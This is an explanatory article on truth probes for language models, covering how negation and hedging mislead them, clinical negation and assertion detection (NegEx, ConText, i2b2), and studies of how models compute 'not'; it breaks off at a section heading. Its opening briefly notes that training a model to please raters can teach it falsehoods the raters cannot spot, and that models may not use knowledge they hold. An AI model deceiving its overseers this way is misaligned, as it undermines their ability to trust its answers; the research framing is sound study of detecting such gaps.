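# Negation, Absence and Hedging in Truth Probes for Language Models

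## What does a truth probe measure, and why do "not" and "possibly" make trouble for it?

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes while reading a sentence to predict whether the sentence is true or false. Researchers build these probes because a model's answers don't reliably reflect the information inside it. A model that learns to imitate human text also picks up human misconceptions. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that training a model to please human raters can also teach it falsehoods that the raters cannot spot. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared probes with answers on negated statements about cities, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", in six base models, which have not had the further training that turns models into assistants.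 The probes separated true from false almost perfectly in every model, but several models did not use that information in their answers.

Most truth probes are trained on plain affirmative sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". Ordinary writing also contains denials, hedges, reports of what other people say, and omissions. Probes trained on plain sentences have failed on some of these, most famously on sentences with "not". Knowing what goes into a probe and what its score represents helps explain why.

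### From a sentence to a vector

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The model then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every token from the previous layer's vectors. These new vectors are called activations. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, write the activation for token i after layer j as h_i^(j), a point in a space of d dimensions. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, work mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. In this model, a ten-token sentence produces 320 activations.

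Information moves between tokens through a mechanism called attention, which in these models lets the activation at each position depend on earlier positions but not later ones. In "Paris is not in France", the activation at "Paris" therefore can't depend on "not" or "France". Only the last token's activation can depend on the whole sentence, so most probes use that one, usually at the full stop.

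Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested whether the full stop is a sensible place to probe for truth. They gave the model LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that ended with the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and asked for a verdict. Then they replaced single activations with those from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", and recorded how far the model's output shifted from FALSE towards TRUE. Swaps at the city name shifted it, as expected, but so did swaps at the end of the statement and its full stop, which suggests that the model stores a kind of summary there. The largest model in the study, with 70 billion parameters, did this for statements about cities but not for statements about Spanish words. The choice of token also matters. When activations were taken at the last word instead of the full stop, the main differences between them sometimes reflected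 the word itself, and sentences ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true.

### Training the probe

Training starts from statements with known truth values. The researcher runs each one through the model, saves the activation at the last token of a chosen layer, and fits a classifier to the saved vectors. The model itself stays as it was. A common choice is the logistic probe, which Poulis and colleagues define as

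p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the activation, μ is the average activation over the training statements, and w is a list of d weights that training adjusts. The dot product multiplies each weight by the matching number in the activation and adds up the results. The function σ maps this sum to a value between 0 and 1. For example, a sum of 0 gives 0.5, and a sum of 2 gives about 0.88. We can picture w as an arrow in activation space, which is the truth direction for that layer. The score depends only on how far along this arrow an activation lies. A mean-difference probe skips the fitting and draws the arrow from the average activation of the false statements to the average activation of the true ones.

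### What an AUROC of 0 means

Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This equals the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one. Suppose two true statements score 0.9 and 0.6, and two false ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in three of the four possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. The AUROC does not depend on a cut-off. A probe that gave every true statement 0.3 and every false one 0.1 would classify every statement as false at a cut-off of 0.5, but its AUROC would still be a perfect 1.

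An AUROC of 0.5 means that the order of the scores carries no information about truth. An AUROC of 0 means that every true statement scores below every false one, which takes as much information as an AUROC of 1 but with the sign reversed. Medical statisticians regularly see reversed scores. *Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces values below 0.5 in diagnostic studies to tests read in the wrong direction. For example, low ejection fraction (the share of its blood that the heart pumps out per beat) points to heart failure, so an analyst who tells the software that larger values mean sicker patients gets an AUROC below 0.5. Reversing the setting fixes this. Laubrock draws on signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that studies how people tell signal from noise, to explain that a bias towards one answer can't push the ordering below chance,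 because it shifts the cut-off equally for all items, so something else must be ordering the items backwards.

Poulis and colleagues found that, in early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on plain city statements scored an AUROC near 0 on the negated versions, meaning it almost always ranked false statements above true ones. Reversing the probe's direction would fix the negated sentences but ruin the affirmative ones, unless something else first sorted the sentences by polarity. Pooling the two kinds of sentence in one test can hide the problem. If half of a test set is affirmative with an AUROC of 1 and the other half is negated with an AUROC of 0, the combined AUROC can be 0.5, the same score as random guessing.

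### Is it truth that the probe picks up?

A classifier with 4,096 adjustable weights can find patterns in many kinds of data, so probes need controls. Bao and colleagues replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and trained four types of probe on the resulting activations for statements about animals. The AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for all four types with the real weights. True and false statements in the standard datasets might also differ in wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks this with classifiers that use only the words, which score close to chance on most of the truth datasets. In one transfer test, from comparisons of numbers to translations of Spanish words, the words-only classifier reached 0.49, while the published probes on the two larger LLaMA-2 models reached 0.97.

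So the probes detect something that the model learned, but it is unclear whether that is truth, because training a probe rewards any property that correlates with the labels. Marks and Tegmark use only simple, uncontroversial factual statements, and they accept that such statements can't separate "true" from "widely believed". *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) lists coherence and likelihood as further candidates for what its probes track. Whatever the property is, there is evidence that it reflects the model's picture of the world more than the world itself. *Believe It or Not* (2025) planted false facts in models, through prompts or through further training on invented documents. On standard truth probes, the planted facts looked like genuine knowledge, and the facts they replaced were classified as false.

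### Probing without labels

A weakness of this method is that someone has to know the answers in advance to provide the labels. Burns and colleagues proposed a way around this called contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies on the fact that a claim and its denial cannot both be true.

The method takes a yes-no question and writes it out twice, once with each answer. In the example that Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, use, the pair is "Cats are mammals. Yes." and "Cats are mammals. No." Call them x⁺ and x⁻. The obvious difference between their activations is the final word, which is of no interest, so CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" versions and the average "No" activation from all the "No" versions. It then looks for a probe p that makes the sum of two penalties small,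 averaged over all the pairs:

consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence loss = [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]²

The consistency loss penalizes pairs whose scores don't add up to 1. Alone, it can be minimized by a useless probe that gives 0.5 to everything. The confidence loss prevents this by penalizing pairs in which neither score is near 0. For scores of 0.9 and 0.2, the consistency loss is 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.04, for a total of 0.05. For scores of 0.5 and 0.5, the losses are 0 and 0.25. The confidence loss alone can also be minimized by a useless probe, one that gives 0 to everything, but the consistency loss for that probe is 1. For its final answer, CCS averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻).

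Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for bias and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The result for UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, is more informative. When Burns and colleagues put other questions with wrong answers before the real question, the accuracy of the model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

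Several features of CCS matter for negation and hedging. Neither loss fixes which end of the direction means "true". Reversing every score, so that 0.9 becomes 0.1, leaves the consistency loss unchanged. It also leaves the confidence loss unchanged if the two scores in each pair add up to 1, which is what the training aims for. A well-trained probe and its mirror image therefore have nearly the same loss. Burns and colleagues dealt with this in their evaluation by taking the better of the two readings on each test set, which is reasonable for their purpose but means that an inverted probe would have received full credit. The denial in a CCS pair is also usually a "No" added at the end rather than a "not" in the middle of a sentence. The confidence loss treats every statement as either true or false, so it pushes the probe towards a firm verdict even on questions the model cannot answer. Sadiekh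 and colleagues warn against treating CCS scores as ordinary probabilities.

### Four quantities in one sentence

A truth probe could measure at least four things, which are easy to confuse when the sentence is plain. The first is the truth of the whole sentence as written. The second is the truth of the embedded claim, the plain statement left after removing the "not", the "may" or the "Ann says". The third is the writer's commitment, meaning how firmly the text presents the claim as true or false. The fourth is the model's own confidence in the claim, which depends on what it learned in training. The table shows all four for each of four sentences that share the embedded claim "Paris is in France", for a model that has learned where Paris is.

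| Sentence | Whole sentence | Embedded claim | Writer's commitment to the claim | Model's confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | True | Certain that it holds | High |
| Paris is not in France | False | True | Certain that it does not hold | High |
| Paris may be in France | True, but oddly weak | True | Possible | High |
| Ann says Paris is in France | True only if Ann says so | True | None; Ann is certain | High |

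The column on commitment follows Saurí and Pustejovsky (2012), *Are You Sure That This Happened?*, whose system labels how texts present events. It places each event on two scales, polarity (positive or negative) and certainty (certain, probable or possible), with an extra value for cases where the source takes no position. Clinical text processing labels findings in a similar way and calls the label assertion status. Saurí and Pustejovsky stress that their labels describe only how the text presents an event, since a text can present an event as certain even if it never happened or the author doubts it. They also show that the choice of verb matters. "Ann knows Paris is in France" commits both Ann and the writer to the claim, while "Ann says Paris is in France" leaves the writer uncommitted.

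In a training set of plain sentences, the whole sentence and the embedded claim are the same. If the model has learned the facts, its confidence is also higher for true claims than for false ones. The writer's commitment never varies, since every sentence states its claim without hedging. A probe can therefore score perfectly on such data by tracking the truth of the sentence, the truth of the claim or the model's confidence, and we can't tell which from its score.

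The word "not" gives a sentence the opposite truth value from the claim it negates. "Paris is not in Italy" is true, but the claim that Paris is in Italy is false, so a probe that had learned to track the claim would rank negated sentences exactly backwards. "May" and "possibly" leave the claim unchanged but lower the writer's commitment to it, which did not vary in the probe's training data. They also make it unclear which of the probe's two labels a sentence should get. "Paris may be in Italy" is a fair report of what someone who has forgotten their geography can't rule out, but it is wrong to someone holding a map.

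There are several ways to measure a model's confidence, and they disagree. *Not One Belief* (2026) reviews work in which the confidence a model states in words and the signal read by an accuracy probe lie along almost unrelated directions. The probability a model assigns to a text is another possible measure, but it is badly misleading for negated statements. Marks and Tegmark measured how the truth of a statement correlates with the probability that the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 assigns to it. The correlation was 0.85 for plain city statements and −0.63 for negated ones. The model still gives France as the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in".

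### Three kinds of absence

"Absent" is as ambiguous as "true". Consider a short medical note: "Cough for three days. No fever." The fever is explicitly absent. Somebody considered it and ruled it out, and in Saurí and Pustejovsky's scheme the note presents it as certainly not holding. Chest pain is absent only in the sense that the note doesn't mention it. The patient may or may not have it, and the doctor may never have asked. Treating the omission as a denial would add a clinical finding that the note doesn't contain.

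A third case is missing knowledge in the model, which does not depend on how the text is worded. "The city of Bokaro is in India" is affirmative and unhedged, but a model that never learned where Bokaro is has no basis for judging it. Saurí and Pustejovsky's scheme has a value for "unknown or uncommitted", which covers sources who do not know about an event, are unaware of it or take no stand on it. Those sources are the writer or people mentioned in the text, so the scheme does not cover a lack of knowledge in the reader, whether a person or a model.

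When a text doesn't mention a fact, a model may or may not know it from training. A model that learned where Paris is still has that information when a text omits it. But training on medical textbooks can't establish whether a particular patient has chest pain, so if the patient's note doesn't mention it, the model has no information about it. A truth probe will still produce a score for "The patient has chest pain", and a low score could reflect either a denial in the note or a lack of information. A score near 0.5 for a single statement doesn't reliably indicate missing knowledge either, because an ordinary two-label probe isn't trained to link that score to missing knowledge.

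Gaps in a model's knowledge may affect the truth direction as well as the score. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a study of small language models, compares a full linear probe with a reading along a single axis. The fewer of the facts a model could produce, the further the single-axis reading fell behind the full probe.

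## How does clinical text processing tell present, absent and possible apart?

Doctors often write down what a patient does not have. Chapman, Chu and Dowling (2007), in *ConText*, examined 90 emergency department reports from a Pittsburgh hospital for mentions of 55 conditions that help to identify acute illness of the lower airways. Of the 1,620 mentions, 773 were denials such as "no fever". A search that counted every mention as a case would have included hundreds of conditions that the patients didn't have. A search for "pneumonia" must exclude "no evidence of pneumonia", because researchers may use the matches to choose patients for a drug study, and health departments may use them to detect outbreaks.

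Early search engines made the problem worse by treating most negation phrases as stop words, common words that an index leaves out (Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues, 2001, *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries*). Deleting the denied findings doesn't solve the problem. OMOP, a standard format for health data, excludes denied conditions from its table of conditions, as Stinard (2026) notes in *ClinicalBench*, a test of question answering over hospital records. Nobody can tell from that table alone whether a doctor ruled out pneumonia or never considered it.

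Clinical software keeps every finding and labels it with an assertion status, such as present, absent or possible. The oldest widely used method assigns this status using a list of phrases and a rule for counting words.

### NegEx on a short note

NegEx, which Chapman and colleagues published in 2001, decides whether a sentence denies a finding. This invented note shows how it works:

> Chest X-ray shows no evidence of pneumonia. No increase in pleural effusion. Patient denies chest pain but has a cough. History of asthma. Father had lung cancer. Return if fever develops.

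(A pleural effusion is fluid around the lungs.)

Before NegEx starts, other software splits the note into sentences, strips the punctuation and matches the text against a standard medical vocabulary. It finds seven terms here: pneumonia, pleural effusion, chest pain, cough, asthma, lung cancer and fever. From then on, each term counts as one word, even a phrase like "chest pain".

NegEx then checks for pseudo-negations, which are phrases that contain a negative word without denying a finding. The 2001 list has ten of them, including "gram negative" (a class of bacteria) and "not rule out". NegEx ignores any "no" or "not" inside such a phrase. "No increase" is also a pseudo-negation, since "No increase in pleural effusion" means that the fluid is there and hasn't grown. The 2001 list omits it, but the 2007 ConText paper includes it.

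NegEx next looks for real triggers. The 2001 version has 25, most of which come before the finding, such as "no evidence of" and "denies". A trigger applies only to findings within its scope, which allows up to five words between the trigger and the finding. "Pneumonia" directly follows "no evidence of" and "chest pain" directly follows "denies", so NegEx marks both as absent.

The window also produces two mistakes in this note. Only four words separate "denies" from "cough" (counting "chest pain" as one), so the cough falls within the scope and NegEx marks it absent too. In the sentence about the effusion, only two words separate "no" from the finding, and the 2001 version doesn't have "no increase" on its list, so it marks the effusion absent as well. Later versions avoid both errors because they recognize "no increase" and have termination terms such as "but", which end the scope before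 the window runs out.

No trigger precedes asthma, lung cancer or fever, so NegEx labels them "not absent", its only alternative to "absent". A search of this note for lung cancer would still return the patient, although the father, not the patient, had the disease.

### Reading NegEx's scores

Chapman and colleagues tested NegEx on 1,000 sentences from discharge summaries, the reports that doctors write when a patient leaves hospital. Half of the sentences contained a negation phrase. Three physicians labelled the 1,235 findings in the full set as present, absent or ambiguous, and 343 were absent.

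NegEx found 267 of the 343 absent findings, a sensitivity (also called recall) of 77.8%. It marked 316 findings absent, and 84.5% of those labels were right, which is its precision. Its specificity was 94.5%, because it correctly left 843 of the 892 other findings unmarked. Stinard mistakenly gives 94.5% as NegEx's precision, which would mean that about one in 18 of its "absent" labels was wrong, but the true figure was closer to one in six. *Evaluation of negation phrases in narrative clinical reports* (2001), a follow-up by the same group, repeats the original result as 84% precision and 78% sensitivity.

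The specificity also depends on the choice of test sentences. NegEx can't wrongly mark a finding as absent in a sentence without a negation phrase, so its specificity was 100% in those sentences, compared with 82.5% in sentences that had one.

The errors were concentrated in a few phrases. "No", "without" and "no evidence of" accounted for 82% of the denials that NegEx found, and all three were reliable. With "not", NegEx was right in only 58% of 24 cases. Chapman and colleagues contrast two sentences with nearly identical grammar, "We did not treat the infection" and "We did not detect an infection". The patient has an infection in the first but not in the second. Counting words cannot separate the two, because the difference depends on what "treat" and "detect" mean.

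NegEx's list of negation phrases included "versus", which was wrong in all 16 cases. A doctor who writes "pneumonia versus bronchitis" is undecided between two diagnoses, but NegEx had only two outputs and marked such findings as absent. Without "versus" on the list, precision would have been 89%. The physicians had called 164 of the findings ambiguous, and the evaluation had to count these as "not absent". Chapman and colleagues concluded that a more complete program would have to represent uncertainty.

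### ConText: whose condition, and when?

ConText applies the same method to two more properties. By default, every finding is affirmed, recent and belongs to the patient. Each property has trigger phrases that change its value for the findings in their scope. "Father" changes the person, "history" changes the time to historical, and "if" or "return" changes it to hypothetical. A historical condition is one that began at least 14 days before the visit.

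The scope normally runs from the trigger to the end of the sentence, unless a termination term ends it sooner. The termination terms depend on the property. In "History of COPD, presenting with shortness of breath", "presenting" ends the scope of "history", so the lung disease COPD is historical and the breathlessness is recent. Some triggers follow the finding. *ContextD*, which applies the method to Dutch records, gives the example "viral infection is ruled out", where the scope runs backwards to the start of the sentence.

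The table compares the 2001 version of NegEx with ConText on the invented note.

| Finding | NegEx (2001) | ConText |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Absent | Negated, recent, patient |
| Pleural effusion | Absent (wrong) | Affirmed, recent, patient |
| Chest pain | Absent | Negated, recent, patient |
| Cough | Absent (wrong) | Affirmed, recent, patient |
| Asthma | Not absent | Affirmed, historical, patient |
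| Lung cancer | Not absent | Affirmed, recent, someone else |
| Fever | Not absent | Affirmed, hypothetical, patient |

In the 90 emergency reports, ConText reached 97% recall and 97% precision on negation. These scores can't be fairly compared with NegEx's much lower original result, because ConText had to handle only 55 conditions and the software that supplied its input had already resolved some of the negations, such as "afebrile" for "no fever". A single physician wrote the reference labels and revised them after seeing where they differed from the software's output.

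The other properties were harder for ConText to identify. For historical conditions, its recall was 67% and its precision 74%, partly because "history" can refer to years or to a few days. Doctors also write "history of heart failure" about patients who still have it, and Stinard found that a newer classifier wrongly labeled such conditions "resolved". ConText did better on hypothetical conditions, with 83% recall and 94% precision. Only eight conditions belonged to someone other than the patient, and ConText found four of them.

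ConText wrongly marked some conditions as negated, including the fever in "patient does not know if she has a fever". Whether she has a fever is unknown, and ConText has no value for missing information.

### Six labels from the 2010 i2b2 challenge

In 2010, the American research centre i2b2 ran a competition in which teams had to assign one of six labels to each medical problem in a set of hospital notes. Its labels and data became the standard test for this task. The table gives an example of each label and the number of cases with that label in the version of the test set used in *Beyond Negation Detection* (Kocaman, Gul and colleagues, 2025). The examples for "conditional" and "possible" come from the i2b2 notes, and the others are simplified.

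| Label | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The patient became hypoxic overnight (short of oxygen) | 8,622 |
| Absent | There was no evidence of diarrhea | 2,594 |
| Possible | Small stroke, nearly recovered, likely embolic | 652 |
| Hypothetical | One tablet every four hours as needed for pain | 445 |
| Conditional | He gets short of breath with one flight of stairs | 148 |
| Associated with someone else | His mother had a heart attack in her fifties | 131 |

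In the "possible" example, the doctor doesn't doubt that the patient had a stroke. "Likely" applies only to its cause, an embolism (a clot that travelled from elsewhere in the body). The stroke therefore needs the label "present" and the embolism "possible", even though both appear in the same hedged sentence.

The six labels also combine several questions into one. A doctor who writes "pneumonia is unlikely" doubts the diagnosis but doesn't rule it out, and an annotator limited to one label has to choose between "absent" and "possible". NegEx has "unlikely" on its trigger list and would mark the pneumonia absent. Apache cTAKES, an open-source program for clinical text, avoids this choice by storing both a polarity (1 or −1) and an uncertainty (0 or 1) for each finding. These two values resemble the two scales of Saurí and Pustejovsky.

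### When only two labels are allowed

Many uses of these labels require a yes or a no. In 2019, a Stanford team released CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays, with labels that a rule-based program had extracted from the radiologists' reports. One possible label was "uncertain", so the team compared several ways of using it to train image classifiers, including counting it as positive, counting it as negative, and keeping it as a separate class.

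No single way of handling uncertain cases worked best for every finding. Counting them as positive worked best for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), while giving them a separate class worked best for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). This may be because radiologists hedge for different reasons. "Possible atelectasis" may be a cautious way of reporting something that is usually there, while a hedge about heart size may describe a borderline case.

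*A natural language processing pipeline for identifying pediatric long COVID symptoms* (2025) shows the problems with forcing a choice between "present" and "absent". Eight experts checked symptoms that software had extracted from patients' notes. The software used seven assertion labels and the experts used five, but the researchers needed only "present" and "absent". Accuracy was much lower when they counted every label other than "present" as "absent" than when they excluded findings with labels other than these two. But the exclusion removed 2,090 findings, half of the total, and the experts had marked 829 of these as present.

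Anyone who trains a truth probe on hedged sentences must also decide whether to label them true or false. If "The patient may have pneumonia" is labelled true, the probe learns something closer to "not ruled out", whereas if it is labelled false, the probe learns something closer to "confirmed". Both are useful to detect, but the AUROC doesn't show which one the researcher chose.

### How accurate are current classifiers?

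Studies in this field usually report an F1 score for each label, calculated as 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. The first three results in the table come from the i2b2 data, and the fourth comes from a different set of hospital notes.

| Classifier | Present | Absent | Possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model of van Aken and colleagues (2021) | 0.979 | 0.972 | 0.786 |
| Fine-tuned model of Kocaman and colleagues (2025) | 0.976 | 0.975 | 0.759 |
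| GPT-4o, tested by Kocaman and colleagues | 0.937 | 0.891 | 0.692 |
| Rule-based classifier of Stinard (2026) | 0.875 | 0.970 | 0.667 |

van Aken, Trajanovska and colleagues (2021), in *Assertion Detection in Clinical Notes*, trained small language models of the BERT type, which read a passage in both directions. Earlier systems had scored at most about 0.64 on "possible", so 0.786 was a clear advance. It didn't fully carry over to other text. On newly labelled notes from a second database, the score for "possible" ranged from 0.59 in physicians' letters to 0.71 in nurses' letters, though with only 34 and 14 cases. "Absent" stayed between 0.89 and 0.98.

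Kocaman and colleagues report an overall score of 0.962 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that they trained further on the i2b2 notes, compared with 0.901 for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They all work for John Snow Labs, which sells software for this task. The test also favoured their model, which had learned the i2b2 annotators' habits from thousands of examples, while GPT-4o was given a short definition of each label and one worked example. GPT-4o was also given altered notes, because the dataset's terms forbid sending the originals to cloud services and the researchers had to disguise personal details and medical terms. So the comparison supports training on local examples but is a poor guide to what current general models can do.

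Neither overall score includes the 148 conditional cases. Of the remaining cases, 69% are "present" and 5% are "possible", so the average depends mostly on "present". If the fine-tuned model had scored 0 on "possible" and the same on everything else, its average would still have been about 0.92.

It is less clear how much these models improve on rules. *A Case Demonstration of the Open Health Natural Language Processing Toolkit* (2024) describes ConText as widely adopted and reports no clear evidence that statistical methods outperform it. The i2b2 results suggest a modest advantage. Kocaman and colleagues' fine-tuned model scored 0.975 on "absent", against 0.929 for a rule-based system they modelled partly on ConText. The rules ran much faster, taking about two seconds per 100 cases on an ordinary processor, while the fine-tuned model took almost five minutes on a graphics processor.

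Stinard's classifier uses 122 trigger patterns in the tradition of NegEx and ConText. Stinard, an emergency physician, labelled 189 findings to test it. Its F1 score was 0.970 for "absent" but 0.667 for "possible". It caught all 15 possible findings (a recall of 1), but half of the findings it labelled possible were not (a precision of 0.50). Fifteen cases are too few to fix the score precisely. In 11 of the 20 errors, the classifier matched a hedge such as "likely" or "concerning for" near a finding that Stinard considered present.

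An example from the same study is "edema, likely due to noncompliance", which means the patient had swelling, probably because they had not followed the treatment. Only the cause is in doubt, but the software recorded the swelling as uncertain. Such errors carry over to whatever uses the labels. Stinard checked 120 of the benchmark's questions, found faults in 78, and traced 28 of those to wrong assertion labels.

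"Possible" is hard to classify partly because human annotators disagree about what it means, which limits how well a classifier can score on it. About 45% of the errors of van Aken and colleagues' best model involved inconsistent data, including phrases such as "consistent with" that some annotators had labelled present and others possible. In the long COVID study, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the experts' agreement was 0.96 when only "present" and "absent" counted, but 0.623 across all five labels.

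### What carries over to truth probes

Clinical labels apply to individual concepts, not whole sentences. "Patient denies chest pain but has a cough" contains one absent finding and one present one, but a probe that reads the activation at the final full stop gives a single score for both. That score can be reasonable for the whole sentence, which is true if the patient has a cough and no chest pain, but it doesn't show which of the two symptoms the patient has. Van Aken and colleagues addressed this by placing special markers around one finding at a time to indicate which one the model should classify. A researcher with a truth probe could instead add a plain claim after the note, such as "The patient has a cough", and read the activation at the end of that claim.

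Reading the activation at the finding itself would be simpler, but in the models that truth probes usually study (though not in BERT-type models), it would miss any later words, such as "was ruled out" in "Pneumonia was ruled out". Those later words matter in practice, because Kocaman and colleagues needed a window of 9 tokens before a finding and 15 after it to cover 95% of the relevant words in the i2b2 notes.

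If a probe gets negated sentences backwards, reversing its score whenever "not" appears may work on simple test sentences, but NegEx's record with the word suggests that this would often fail elsewhere. Reversing the score for "We did not treat the infection" would mark the infection as absent when the patient has it. A repair has to establish what the "not" applies to, and a language model may do this better than a five-word window.

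"Possible" is likely to be the hardest category for probes too. It is rare, people disagree about when it applies, and a hedge near a finding may apply to something else. A probe that gives "edema, likely due to noncompliance" a lower score than "edema due to noncompliance" may have detected doubt about the cause, doubt about the edema, or just the word "likely".

The clinical definition of a correct answer does not carry over to truth probes. The physicians who labelled NegEx's test sentences judged what the note's writer had described, without examining the patients. If an X-ray missed a case of pneumonia, "no evidence of pneumonia" is still labelled "absent", and a classifier that agrees is scored as correct. "No evidence of" doesn't literally deny the disease, but medical convention treats it as a denial. An assertion classifier therefore measures the writer's commitment. An F1 of 0.97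 on "absent" shows that denials are easy to recognize in text, which is a different task from judging whether they are true.

The table below maps the six labels to probe outputs. It assumes the note is accurate and is the only source of information about the patient. "Neither" means the note supports neither the claim nor its denial. An ordinary two-label probe has no such output, though some three-way probes do. For facts a model learned in training, the last column would depend on those facts instead of the note.

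| Assertion status | Sentence in the note | Output for the whole sentence | Plain claim | Output for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | The patient has pneumonia | True | The patient has pneumonia | True |
| Absent | The patient does not have pneumonia | True | The patient has pneumonia | False |
| Possible | The patient may have pneumonia | True, if "may" means "not ruled out" | The patient has pneumonia | Neither |
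| Conditional | The patient wheezes in cold air | True | The patient is wheezing now | Neither, unless the note mentions cold air now |
| Hypothetical | Take one tablet if needed for pain | None, since an instruction is not true or false | The patient is in pain | Neither |
| Associated with someone else | The patient's father had lung cancer | True | The patient has lung cancer | Neither |
| No label (not mentioned) | No sentence | None | The patient has diabetes | Neither |

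## How does a language model compute "not"?

NegEx handles "not" with a list of phrases and a word count. A language model has no such list, and whatever it does with "not" comes from learning to predict the next word in its training text. A truth probe that reads the activation at the full stop can only score a denial correctly if the model has combined "not" with the claim by then.

### Early models detected "not" without applying it

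In *What BERT is not* (2019), Allyson Ettinger gave the model BERT the openings "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a", and compared the probabilities it gave to "bird" and "tree" as the next word. Adding "not" should make "tree" more probable than "bird", but it had little effect. Ettinger took the sentences from a 1983 experiment by Ira Fischler and colleagues, who recorded people's N400, a brain response that is stronger for unexpected words. The N400 was also stronger for "tree" than for "bird", with or without "not".

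BERT might have lost the "not" in its layers, or kept it and failed to apply it. Singh, Goel and colleagues distinguished between these explanations in *Probing Negation in Language Models*, using RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two later models of the same type. RoBERTa completes both "Germany is a member of" and "Germany is not a member of" with "NATO". Yet a linear classifier trained on only 500 sentences could tell from the final layer with 98% accuracy whether a sentence contained "not". Its accuracy fell to 50% when a random three-letter string replaced "not", so the classifier was responding to the word rather than the extra length.

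The researchers then trained a truth probe on 1,000 plain facts. It classified 78% of new plain facts correctly in RoBERTa and 76% in DeBERTa, but only 26% of negated ones in both models. That is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the probe was still mostly scoring the embedded claim.

A linear probe trained on 7,000 sentences of each polarity reached only 64% to 68% accuracy, because a sentence's truth is an "exclusive or" of two conditions. The sentence is true when exactly one of these holds: its embedded claim is true, or it contains "not". If the activations store the two facts separately, a linear probe can get at most three of the four combinations right, or 75%. A small neural network, which can combine the two facts itself, reached 83% to 85%. The models had therefore stored both facts, but had not combined them in a form that a linear probe could detect.

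The models did compute whether two sentences contradicted each other. When Singh and colleagues paired sentences such as "Germany is a member of NATO. Germany is not a member of NATO", a linear classifier separated contradictory pairs from consistent ones with 94% accuracy in RoBERTa and 98% in DeBERTa. So these models compared the polarity of the two sentences, but didn't combine polarity with what they had learned about the world.

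### Suppression or construction?

Newer models that generate text do more with "not". To complete the prompt "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" with "dog", a model has to combine "not" with "amphibian". Adding up the two words' separate contributions can't produce "dog", because "amphibian" alone suggests "frog" and "not" can precede any concept, so it suggests no particular animal.

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) tested two hypotheses about how a model processes a phrase such as "not an amphibian". The first is suppression, in which the model promotes words for animals and then demotes those for amphibians. The second is construction, in which the model builds a new vector that represents "not an amphibian", and this vector promotes suitable answers such as "mammal".

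They wrote 162 questions in four phrasings each, which gave 648 pairs of prompts. The affirmative prompt in each pair has "indeed" where the negated one has "not". Each pair has two candidate answers, here "frog" and "dog". In six base models of about 7 billion parameters each, they compared the two candidates' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next word.

Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the right candidate has the higher logit. Sensitivity is the share of pairs in which changing "indeed" to "not" moves the gap between the logits in the right direction, by any amount. Suppose the logit for "frog" is 4 higher than the logit for "dog" on the affirmative prompt and 1 higher on the negated one. "Frog" falls from about 55 times as probable as "dog" to less than 3 times, so the pair counts towards sensitivity. But "frog" still has the higher logit,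 so the negated answer is wrong.

| Model | Accuracy, affirmative (%) | Accuracy, negated (%) | Sensitivity (%) | Accuracy, negated, with late attention cut (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

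All six models answered over 90% of affirmative prompts correctly, but only about half of the negated ones. Yet "not" moved the logits in the right direction in over 95% of pairs. The choice of candidate answers explains little of the gap in accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues averaged over several right and wrong answers per prompt, accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 53% and 64%, still far below the affirmative scores. Sensitivity, the measure behind the 95% figure, is lenient because it counts even the smallest shift. High sensitivity shows that "not" has an effect, but not that the model has identified which answers are correct.

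Zhou and colleagues think the 50% figure reflects a bias towards the affirmative answer rather than guessing between the two candidates. They looked for the origin of this bias in saved copies of OLMo-2 from different stages of training. Accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early on, then partly recovered and levelled off. A model that was only guessing would not have such a dip. It looks as if the model first learned that "amphibian" goes with "frog", and later learned to partly account for "not".

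### Following "not an amphibian" through the layers

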